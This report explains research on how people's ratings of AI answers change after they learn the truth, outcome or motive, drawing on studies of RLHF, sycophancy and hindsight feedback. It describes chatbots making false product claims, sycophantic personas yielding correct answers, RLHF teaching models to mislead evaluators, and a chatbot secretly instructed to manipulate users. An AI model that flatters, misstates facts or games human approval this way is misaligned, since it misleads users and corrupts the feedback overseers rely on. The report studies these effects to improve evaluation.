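# Re-rating AI answers after the truth or the outcome is known

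## What is measured when someone rates an AI answer twice?

Re-rating is a research design that tests how much people's approval of an AI assistant depends on what they do not yet know. A person asks an assistant such as ChatGPT a question and scores the answer. The person then learns whether the answer was right, or what resulted from following it, and scores the answer again. Because the answer has not changed, any change in the score has to come from the person.

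The scores matter because companies use them to shape the assistants. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. People compare samples of the assistant's conversation and pick the ones they prefer. A program called a reward model learns from their choices to predict such preferences. The assistant is then trained to produce what the reward model scores highly. People mostly give this feedback during a conversation or right after it, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out, so they have not yet acted on the answer or checked it.

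A user can like an answer that isn't right. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user instead of giving accurate answers or useful criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026) warn in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that a response may receive a favourable rating because it agrees with the user, and a single rating doesn't show whether this happened. If RLHF uses enough ratings given for agreement, the assistant can learn to flatter.

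### One session from start to finish

Liang and colleagues ran a shopping experiment that includes every step of the design. The participant visits an online shop and sees three products with their features hidden. The participant has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). A chatbot has the full product table. In one table from the paper, television A costs $1,807 and has 8K, B costs $1,475 and has 8K, and C costs $953 and has only 4K.

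Suppose the chatbot claims that C also has 8K. The participant can ask about the feature, ask about the price, or decide. Believing C is a bargain, the participant buys it and rates the service 5 out of 5. This is the *immediate rating*, the score a user gives before learning whether the answer was right or what followed from it. The participant then learns that the television does not have 8K. This is the *reveal*, the information that arrives between the two ratings. The participant now rates the service 2, which is the *hindsight rating*. The *rating shift* is the hindsight rating minus the immediate rating, here 2 − 5 = −3. A negative shift means that approval fell. Finally, the participant chooses whether to keep or return the television, which gives the researchers an action to compare with the two scores.

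The first score in this example is *uninformed approval*, a high immediate rating that the user would not have given if they had known facts that were already knowable. Here, the knowable fact was the true resolution, which was in the chatbot's table from the start.

Participants who buy nothing also rate twice, although they learn nothing between the two ratings. Their scores are only weak evidence of how much ratings change without new information, because people who decline to buy may differ from people who buy. A proper *no-reveal control* is a group that the researchers pick at random to rate twice with no new information.

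The same steps can stretch over days of ordinary life. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension for this and illustrate it with Alice, a graduate student who asks ChatGPT for affordable places to visit in the summer. A small window prompts Alice to rate the conversation. When Alice later books a trip, the confirmation email triggers the extension to show the old conversation again and ask whether Alice would now rate it differently. No researcher controls the reveal, which is whatever Alice happened to learn while comparing prices and booking.

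### What the reveal can contain

The simplest reveal is to show the rater the correct answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions on gardening, mechanics and medicine. Participants studied a screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds, then rated their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it. The next screen gave the correct response and stated whether the chatbot had been right, and participants then rated both again. In one version, the chatbot wrongly advised watering a snake plant every day and standing it in direct sunlight. In another, it multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and so gave a block's acceleration as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2.

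Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also showed people the correct answers, but measured reliance rather than approval. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic, probability and facts, discussed five of them with an assistant, and revised their own answers. In some conditions they then saw the correct answer. Jones and colleagues measured reliance by how far each conversation moved the participant's answer and confidence. Reliance and approval need separate measurements because people can follow advice they don't think much of, or ignore an answer they admire. Jones and colleagues add that in many areas of life people are never given the correct answer.

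A reveal can also be a fact that the assistant could see and the user could not, like the resolution of the television. This resembles an answer key, but it also matters for blame. An assistant that gets a treaty wrong may not know the right answer, whereas the shop's chatbot could see the correct entry and still told the customer something else.

In other cases, the rater learns an outcome that depends partly on chance. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, wrote three stories of this kind, about airline tickets, a winter jacket and a stock-market investment. In the ticket story, an AI system that analyses fares advises a traveller to wait before buying, and the price then goes up. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy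 from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. The physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. If an AI assistant had recommended the operation based on those figures, its advice would have been identical in both versions.

### Three things a rating may be about

A user who gives an answer 4 out of 5 may mean that its statements are true, that it was a good answer given what could be known when the assistant gave it, or that things went well for whoever followed it. These judgments can differ once the truth or outcome is known, but before then they tend to agree, because a user who believes an answer will usually also think it sensible and expect to do well by following it.

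The ticket story, with some invented details, shows how one reveal can change three scores differently. The assistant accurately reports that fares on the route fell in the last two weeks before departure in four of the past five years. It predicts that the fare will fall again and advises waiting. The user would give it 4 each for correctness, quality of advice and how things went. Then the fare climbs from €200 to €260. The user refuses to pay that and finds a €120 train that arrives the same evening. The prediction was false, so the correctness score drops to 1. The advice rested on the best available evidence, so its quality score should stay at 4. (A strict judge might take off a point for overconfidence, but that fault was visible before the fare moved.) The journey was cheaper than the user expected, so the score for how things went rises to 5.

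If a researcher asks the same user "how satisfied are you?", the answer could reflect any of the three shifts or a blend of them, and the researcher would not know which. Liang and colleagues wrote a satisfaction scale for the simulated customers in their study, which are language models playing shoppers. On that scale, 1 point means misleading or incorrect information, irrelevant replies and a frustrating conversation, while 4 points means accurate information, relevant replies and a smooth conversation. The scale has no obvious place for a smooth conversation full of falsehoods, and its descriptions don't mention how the purchase turned out.

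Liang and colleagues therefore score the result separately, using a formula they call true utility. A shopper who buys nothing gets 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. For someone who needs 8K and chooses among the three televisions above, buying B scores 1, A scores 1,475/1,807, or about 0.82, and C scores −1. This score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it can be used to check the satisfaction rating.

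Another remedy is to split up the question. Gebreegziabher and colleagues ask separately how helpful, accurate, relevant, trustworthy, easy to follow and harmful a response was. Naveed and Fain measure respect, trust and satisfaction separately, though their participants rate only once. But even a narrow question can be about something other than the answer being rated. The trust question in Warren and colleagues' study concerns "the responses from this AI chatbot" in general, so the second score is partly a forecast of how the chatbot will do on other questions. A user could reasonably lower that forecast after one bad error, which is different from lowering their rating of the answer itself.

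None of these questionnaires includes a direct question about whether the answer was good given what could be known at the time. Baron and Hershey did ask this about human decisions. Their participants judged "the decision itself, the quality of thinking that went into it" on a scale from clearly correct to inexcusable.

### Sound advice with bad results, and the reverse

When quality and result are judged separately, they can combine in four ways. Mark Otto, a retired government statistician, names all four, partly in poker terms, in *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). The table applies his names to an assistant that advises someone on savings they will not need for twenty years.

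| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound advice:** spread the money over a broad fund | The fund grows: a deserved win | Markets crash and the fund loses a third of its value: a bad beat |
| **Unsound advice:** put everything into one company because of a rumour | The share price doubles: dumb luck | The company fails: just deserts |

In a deserved win or a case of just deserts, a user who looks only at the result will still judge the advice correctly. In the other two cases, the result can mislead. After a bad beat, the hindsight rating may drop although the assistant did nothing wrong. After dumb luck, it may hold steady or even rise, so a researcher who looks only for falling scores will miss the bad advice. Otto regards dumb luck as the most harmful of the four because it teaches people to repeat bad decisions.

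Luck affects the second rating less when raters are shown an answer key rather than an outcome, but it still has some effect. An assistant that guesses a date will sometimes be right, and checking the date against the key won't show whether the assistant knew it or guessed.

### Why the same person rates twice

Researchers could show the reveal to one group, withhold it from another, and compare the average scores. Asking the same person twice has the advantage that it can remove differences in how generously people score. We can treat each score as the sum of what the person thinks of the answer, how generous that person is with points, and random noise. Generosity varies a good deal between people, so a 3 from one user may mean the same as a 5 from another. But if it stays constant within a person, it cancels when the researcher subtracts the first score from the second. A generous user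 who goes from 5 to 3 and a severe one who goes from 3 to 1 have both shifted by −2. The remaining difference is the person's change of opinion plus the noise in the two scores.

Baron and Hershey had each participant judge matching cases that differed only in how they ended. They note that this design makes small effects easier to tell from random error but also shrinks them, because people remember their earlier response. Someone who gave an answer a 4 a minute ago may repeat that rating to be consistent.

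It is harder to determine what a change in rating consists of. The buyer of television C lowered the score by 3 points on learning that the chatbot had misdescribed the product. That is a *justified revision*, the part of a rating shift that is warranted by what the reveal shows about the answer's quality. Now suppose that a patient's family, knowing the 8% risk, gives an assistant 5 points for recommending the bypass operation, and 2 points after the patient dies. The shift is again −3, but this time it is *outcome bias*, which means letting a result change one's judgment of a decision when it provides no new information about the decision's quality. *Hindsight bias* can add to the shift. People who know a result overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, so the family may come to believe that the assistant should have foreseen the death.

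Feelings about the result can also affect the score. Stachowicz and Idzikowska distinguish regret from disappointment. Regret compares what happened with what another choice would have brought, while disappointment compares it with what would have happened in better circumstances. A traveller who paid too much for a ticket may feel either or both, but neither feeling is a judgment of the advice.

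Many real cases will be mixtures. Suppose an assistant recommends a company's shares without mentioning the heavy debts in its published accounts. The shares collapse, the user learns of the debts and the loss on the same day, and the score falls from 5 to 1. Some of those four points are for the omission and some are for the lost money, but we can't tell how many are for each from the two scores alone. Gebreegziabher and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they cannot fully separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias in their own data.

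## Why do people approve of wrong or flattering answers before they know the truth?

People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't already know, so they have trouble telling a right answer from a wrong one. The truth of an answer can affect the immediate rating only if the user can recognise it. In a study by Jones and colleagues, assistants argued for an answer that the researchers had chosen, which could be true or false. The first conversation was about a question that the participant had answered with high confidence. When the assistant disagreed, it changed the participant's answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. The last conversation was about a question that the participant had been unsure of, and true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. In one experiment, assistants succeeded with 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones,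 a gap that could easily be chance. People use what they know about a subject to judge an answer, but have to rely on something else when they know little about it.

### Cues that stand in for correctness

One such cue is how sure the assistant sounds. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI distorts people's view of their own competence, describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. Participants' confidence stayed high after the system was gone. Feedback during the task reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A language model can state a wrong answer as firmly as a right one, so how sure it sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right.

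The effect of fluency is harder to isolate. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an experiment in which several people thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Either the smooth prose or the content may have given them that impression.

The evidence on whether longer answers are more persuasive is mixed. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants had answered the test question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant persuaded 42% of them to accept the wrong answer in a conversation of up to five minutes, but only 17% with a one-line hint that gave an answer and no reasons. Conversations are longer than hints, but they also include reasons and replies to objections. In an earlier experiment, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive than shorter ones, so the number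 of words may matter little by itself.

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a warm tone makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right about three and wrong about three. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot sometimes named Asian elephants. Some participants saw plainly worded answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the plain one.

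These participants could check the answers using a button on the page that opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Some checked every time, while others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and little on the particular answer.

Praise may work in a similar way. Of the persuasive strategies that Jones and colleagues identified in their transcripts, flattery was the most strongly associated with success. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly choose which participants the assistant would flatter.

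### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

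In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. People who consulted it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% correctly when it was wrong.

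The figure of about 80% covers only the times people opened the chat, which they did for about half of the questions. Across all questions for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, people consulted it and followed it about 42% of the time. Some of them would have made the same mistake unaided, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm.

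Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were in their own answers. Those with access to a chatbot averaged 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. The study did not ask people to rate the chatbot's answers, but if they had rated them at that point, they would have had little reason to mark them down.

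In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants who got neither money nor feedback. Because the first group got both, we can't tell how much each contributed.

The people whose judgments train assistants can also approve wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. RLHF did not make the model better at these tasks, but it made the model's mistakes more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems.

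Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that using an assistant for longer doesn't protect people from being misled by it. Participants who weren't shown the correct answers had four conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time. In the fifth, it still changed their answers 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an assistant that had always been right. The researchers had instructed these assistants to persuade, whereas Wen and colleagues studied persuasiveness that arose from ordinary training.

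### When the answer takes the user's side

Many people ask assistants about their own conduct, and there an answer can flatter without stating a false fact. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice of this kind in three experiments with 2,405 participants. They had registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. (The 2025 preprint gives 1,604 participants because it covers only two of the experiments.)

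Two experiments used disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each dispute, the forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster, without knowing the verdict, and read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

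Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by 25% in the live chat and by up to 62% in the imagined disputes, and were 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effect on approval was modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chat.

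In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a friendly tone could explain this by varying tone separately, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings or to how right people felt they were, and it had only a small effect on one measure of trust. This seems to conflict with Yazan and colleagues' result, but they measured which answer people chose on obscure factual questions, where people had little besides tone to judge by. In a quarrel, people can see whose side a reply takes, and that may matter more to them than its tone.

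Cheng and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. They compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of the user's behaviour, so the gap in ratings may have arisen because people like support, because they dislike criticism, or both. Neutral replies would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

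In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective chatbot for the other. The sycophantic chatbot went along with students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, while the corrective one pointed out those mistakes. With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement a full repair would have brought, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one, although results varied widely between students.

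The students nevertheless gave the two chatbots equal ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them. They could see test scores for their own program, but not how much better a full repair would have scored. Unlike participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the students did not rate the sycophantic chatbot higher for agreeing with them, but they did not rate it lower for its bad help either.

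The corrective chatbot did not lose approval either, perhaps because of how it corrected students. In the example Bo and colleagues give, it begins with "Great idea" before addressing the misconceptions. This suggests that people can accept correction without giving it lower ratings, though with 24 students the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Accuracy and satisfaction side by side

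Naveed and Fain measured both accuracy and approval for the same four versions of an assistant. All four used GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their standing instructions. The *baseline* persona had no special instructions. The *objective* persona had to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to change it. The *soft-sycophantic* persona had to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the *hard-sycophantic* persona was told never to say that the user was wrong.

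Naveed and Fain measured accuracy under pressure with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. After the assistant answered, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer. They also gave the personas a general knowledge test without this pressure. Real people then used the assistants in two studies. In one, 200 participants discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, and rated the conversations on five-point scales. In the other, 198 participants wrote two emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback. The table compares the results. Satisfaction is shown as the statistically adjusted difference from the objective persona.

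| Persona | Accuracy, no pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective | Discussions in which the user's opinion changed | Gain in writing score (scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | – | 36.1% | 0.337 |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | +0.64 | 37.7% | 0.285 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | +0.47 | 35.7% | 0.316 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | +0.52 | 38.9% | 0.239 |

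The two accuracy columns come from different questions, so personas should be compared only within a column. The personas had similar knowledge but differed greatly in how readily they gave up a correct answer. The persona that was best at keeping its correct answers got the lowest satisfaction rating, averaging 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Participants also trusted it less than the baseline and found it less respectful than any of the others.

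However, neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on satisfaction, trust or respect. The baseline was already quite agreeable. In one set of survey questions, its answers matched the user's stated view 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

The choice of persona also made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. The email result may not apply to harder tasks, because Naveed and Fain suspect that this one was too easy for some participants to show a difference. People who talked to the objective persona became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, but the evidence for an effect weakened when Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

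These results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The participants who gave the satisfaction scores never saw the TruthfulQA conversations, and the proposals they discussed have no correct answer. Naveed and Fain say their data can't show whether users would prefer a less accurate assistant.

The personas' instructions also differed in several ways. The objective persona had to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and admit when it was unsure, while both sycophantic personas had to be warm and avoid expressing doubt. Any of these differences could have lowered users' satisfaction with the objective persona, even if users didn't mind being contradicted. To tell which mattered, researchers would have to vary accuracy, agreement and warmth separately in the same conversations.

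### Uninformed approval or a taste for warmth?

Unlike the buyers in the shopping experiment, participants in this section's studies never re-rated an answer after learning the truth or the outcome, so none of these studies can show directly that their approval was uninformed. How confidently we can predict the missing ratings depends on what the user wanted from the answer.

A person who asks for the price of the ball in a logic puzzle wants the right price, and will probably think less of an answer after learning that it was wrong. Jones and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. After the conversations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in real life. The assistant that was always wrong in the first four conversations scored 2.5 among people who had seen the correct answers and 3.9 among people who had not. The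 two groups came from experiments run at different times, and they rated the assistant rather than a particular answer. Still, the gap is in the direction we would expect if people approve of wrong answers because they don't know they are wrong.

It is less clear why people approve of flattering advice about a quarrel. For example, a woman who has argued with her sister might ask an assistant whether she was unfair, and rate the answer 5 out of 5 when it tells her that her reaction was understandable. She might give that rating because she took the answer for an impartial judgment, or because she knew the assistant was being kind and wanted kindness that evening. In the first case, she may lower the score when she learns that most outsiders would blame her. In the second, her rating expresses an informed preference for warmth, and the outsiders' opinion gives her no reason to change it.

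Some evidence suggests that people do not knowingly choose flattery over correction. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which are not words people use for something they value for its kindness. Most of Bo and colleagues' students could not have been making that choice, since they saw no difference between the chatbots. People also say they want the truth. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI.

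However, none of this shows how many of the high ratings would have fallen once participants knew the truth. A person can want truth from assistants in general and comfort in a particular conversation. Some participants called the chatbot objective, but others may have recognized the flattery and enjoyed the support anyway. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, and this did not change how strongly sycophancy affected them. But being told that an AI system wrote a reply doesn't tell a person that it was written to please.

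To test why people approve of supportive answers, researchers could tell participants after the first rating that the chatbot had been instructed to take their side, then ask them to rate the answer again. A lower second rating would suggest that the participant had mistaken the support for an independent opinion. An unchanged rating could mean that the participant liked the warmth or wanted to appear consistent.

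Telling participants the forum's verdict would be a weaker test, because the verdict reflects the norms of the forum's users, as Cheng and colleagues note, and a participant might reasonably disagree with it. A question such as whether a four-day week should become standard has no verdict to reveal.

Even then, users can learn something about the assistant. Naveed and Fain gave each persona two versions of 1,591 conflicts, one from each side. The hard-sycophantic persona told both sides they were not at fault in 63% of the conflicts, compared with 25% for the baseline and 19% for the objective persona. If the woman in the example learned that the assistant would have reassured her sister just as readily, she would have reason to rate its advice lower, even if nobody could tell her which of them had been unfair.

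## What happens to ratings when users learn whether the assistant was right?

Researchers have run few experiments in which people rate an AI answer, learn whether it was right, and then rate it again. The clearest is the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, which asked for a second rating, unlike the studies in the previous section. Customers of a misleading chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average before they learned whether it was right, and 2.65 afterward.

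### Two chatbots with the same first rating

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios with one of two chatbots, assigned at random, with 100 people per chatbot. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8b, a small language model made by Meta. The researchers had trained one, the immediate-feedback chatbot, on preferences that simulated customers gave right after a conversation. They had trained the other, the hindsight-trained chatbot, on preferences that simulated customers gave after seeing how the purchase turned out.

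Participants picked their questions from a short menu and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance. After that, each session ran like the television example at the start of the report. The regret rate is the share of buyers who returned their product.

| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Mean hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
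| Mean rating shift | −1.09 | +0.02 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Mean true utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. But they differed in true utility, a score that ignores customers' opinions. Leaving the shop with nothing scores 0, and the immediate-feedback chatbot's average was negative, so by this measure its customers would have done better on average by not buying.

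Because only unsuitable purchases score −1, the mean and spread of the utility scores give a rough estimate of how many people bought the wrong product. About half of the immediate-feedback chatbot's customers did, compared with between 6% and 15% of the hindsight-trained chatbot's. If only the misled half lowered their ratings, they did so by about two points on average. The standard deviation of the immediate-feedback chatbot's ratings also rose from 0.94 before the reveal to 1.55 after it, which is consistent with some customers lowering their ratings sharply while others kept theirs the same. The standard deviation for the hindsight-trained chatbot barely changed.

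Liang and colleagues also tested whether customers who gave higher immediate ratings had made better purchases. Higher ratings went with better purchases for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but the researchers found no significant relationship for the immediate-feedback chatbot (p = 0.47). This is probably because the hindsight-trained chatbot was more truthful, so its customers knew roughly what they were buying, while customers of the immediate-feedback chatbot could be equally pleased whether or not it had misled them. Even for the hindsight-trained chatbot, the immediate rating was only a rough guide, since with 100 people a p-value of 0.0005 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match.

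### A false claim about 8K resolution

One sample conversation in the paper shows how a customer comes to approve of bad advice. The customer is simulated and the chatbot is Llama-2-7b, an older model also trained on immediate feedback, so this is not one of the human sessions.

The customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. The chatbot has a product table that the customer does not see. It lists television A at $1,860 with 8K, B at $1,010 with no resolution given, and C at $1,438 with 8K. When the customer asks which televisions qualify, the chatbot correctly names A and C. Then it recommends B as the cheapest choice and claims that B "still has an 8K resolution". The customer buys B and explains that it meets the requirement and costs the least.

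At this point the customer has good reason to give a high rating. An attentive reader might notice that the reply contradicts itself, because it had just left B off the list of 8K televisions, but the customer can't check which statement is right. The chatbot had no basis for its claim about B. If it had said that the listing gave no resolution, the customer could have bought C, as the simulated customer of the hindsight-trained version did. The customer would be justified in lowering the score after learning this.

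### How much of the fall is a change of mind about the answer?

The human study had no control group that rated twice without a reveal, so we can't say directly how far ratings would have drifted on their own. The hindsight-trained chatbot's customers are a partial substitute, because they also rated twice, a few moments apart, and their average hardly moved. If rating a second time were enough to lower scores by a point, their average should have fallen too. However, many of these customers received good news between the two ratings, which could have hidden a small downward drift.

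The second question also differed from the first. Participants first rated their satisfaction with the service, then their long-term satisfaction in light of what they had learned. Someone could find the chatbot pleasant and clear but give a lower second score because they expected to be unhappy with a television that lacks 8K. Both chatbots' customers answered the same pair of questions, so the change of wording can't by itself explain why only one average fell. But it makes it harder to tell whether the misled customers had changed their minds about the answer, the chatbot or the purchase.

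People who bought nothing were not told whether the chatbot had been right. If their ratings stayed the same, buyers' ratings fell by more than the 1.09-point average. Some non-buyers may also have had reasons to complain that they never discovered. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that no product has the required feature will leave without buying and never learn that the chatbot was mistaken.

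Buyers learned only whether their own product had the feature, so they could still approve of misleading advice. In another of the paper's simulated conversations, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained with hindsight says that only model A, at $950, has them. Model B also has them and costs $770, but the customer can't see this and buys A. The reveal given to the human buyers would have confirmed that A's racks were adjustable without showing that a cheaper model had them too. So the hindsight-trained chatbot's steady 3.7 may include some approval that a fuller reveal would have removed.

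The paper's test of the fall in ratings is also odd, because it is described as comparing a group without hindsight to a group with it, although the same people gave both ratings. The published p-value, about 4 in a billion, is close to what the means and standard deviations give if we treat the two sets of 100 scores as coming from different people. The appropriate test would use the change in each person's rating. The choice of test doesn't affect the conclusion that the average fell, because the fall would be more than four standard errors even if the scores paired up in the least favourable way possible. But the averages don't show how many people dropped from 5 to 1 and how many kept the same rating.

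More seriously, the 100 customers of each chatbot were spread over only ten scenarios with prepared replies. People who asked the same questions in the same scenario presumably saw the same replies, so the comparison includes far fewer independent examples of good and bad advice than participants. However, Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained chatbot consistently did better when they looked at the scenarios separately.

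Finally, nobody in the study spent their own money or received a television. Participants earned $1.10, typically finished in just under five minutes, and rated their "long-term" satisfaction moments after an imaginary purchase. A real customer who had to repack a television might be much angrier. But a real customer might not discover the fault for weeks, or might not connect it with what the chatbot had said. The researchers announced the fault and immediately asked for a new score, which may have hinted that the score should change.

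### Learning the assistant's motive

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had people re-rate a chatbot's advice after learning what it had been instructed to do. Each of the 488 participants asked for advice on a topic such as working long hours or paying for a service to meet people. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer users towards a harmful goal. If a user asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might push them towards risky decisions.

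During the conversation, 238 participants saw warnings that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden aims, while the other 250 saw an ordinary chat window. Afterwards, everyone rated the advice on seven-point scales. The researchers then disclosed that they had instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants and explained what its aim had been. Participants then rated the advice again.

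| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | No warnings: before and after the reveal | Warnings during the chat: before and after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| Plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

This reveal was about motive, so participants who lowered their accuracy rating did so without hearing that any particular statement was false. That can still be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to doubt a financial adviser's claims before checking them if you learn that the adviser earns a commission on every sale. But some of the chatbot's statements may have been true, and a participant who marked them all down equally would have gone too far.

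Every participant received the reveal, so this study also lacks a no-reveal control. The warned group gives some idea of what one might have shown. These people had already read about the chatbot's tactics and aims, so they learned less from the reveal, yet their accuracy rating still fell by 0.61 points. The confirmation may have removed their remaining doubts. People may also feel they should lower a score when a researcher tells them they have been manipulated and asks the same questions again. The unwarned group's accuracy rating fell by 0.98 points, and the extra 0.37 is better evidence that the new information had an effect. For helpfulness and the intention to act on the advice, the difference between the two groups' shifts could be due to chance.

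The second ratings also show how much the timing of information can matter. By the end, both groups knew what the chatbot had been trying to do, but people who learned it late still gave the advice a higher accuracy rating (3.93) than people who saw warnings during the chat did (3.15). The late learners may have kept their second score close to their first to be consistent, as Baron and Hershey suspected of their own participants. The conversations may also have differed, because warned users could challenge the chatbot, which was instructed to back off when a user resisted. If consistency is part of the explanation, a hindsight rating understates how much the first rating depended on ignorance.

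People lowered their opinion of AI assistants in general much less than their opinion of this advice. Among those who saw no warnings, agreement that AI assistants usually give useful and competent advice fell from 5.26 before the study to 5.04 after the reveal.

### Trust in an assistant after a known error

In most other experiments where participants learn whether the assistant was right, researchers then ask about the assistant or its next answer. Even the second ratings in Warren and colleagues' study were of trust in the chatbot and the overall impression it made. Such studies help explain why one exposed error often does limited damage to an assistant's reputation.

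In *Believe in Artificial Intelligence?*, Amaro, Barra and colleagues studied 62 students at the University of Salerno in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The students asked ChatGPT prepared questions, with the correct answers beside them. The researchers had chosen some questions because ChatGPT got them wrong, including a puzzle about the number of neon fish in an aquarium and a question about a character in a Rossini opera. A control group saw only correct answers. A second group saw the false answers before the correct ones, and a third saw them in the reverse order.

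At the end, students rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The control group averaged 5.25, and the two groups that had seen errors averaged 4.5 combined, still above the middle of the scale. The order made a large difference. Students who saw the errors first averaged 4.20, while those who saw them last averaged 4.99, which was not significantly below the control group. Satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.81 for the group that saw errors first, 8.30 for the group that saw them last, and 8.14 for the control group. The group that saw errors first had finished on correct answers, so its low scores weren't just a reaction to what students had seen most recently. Each group had only about 20 students, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

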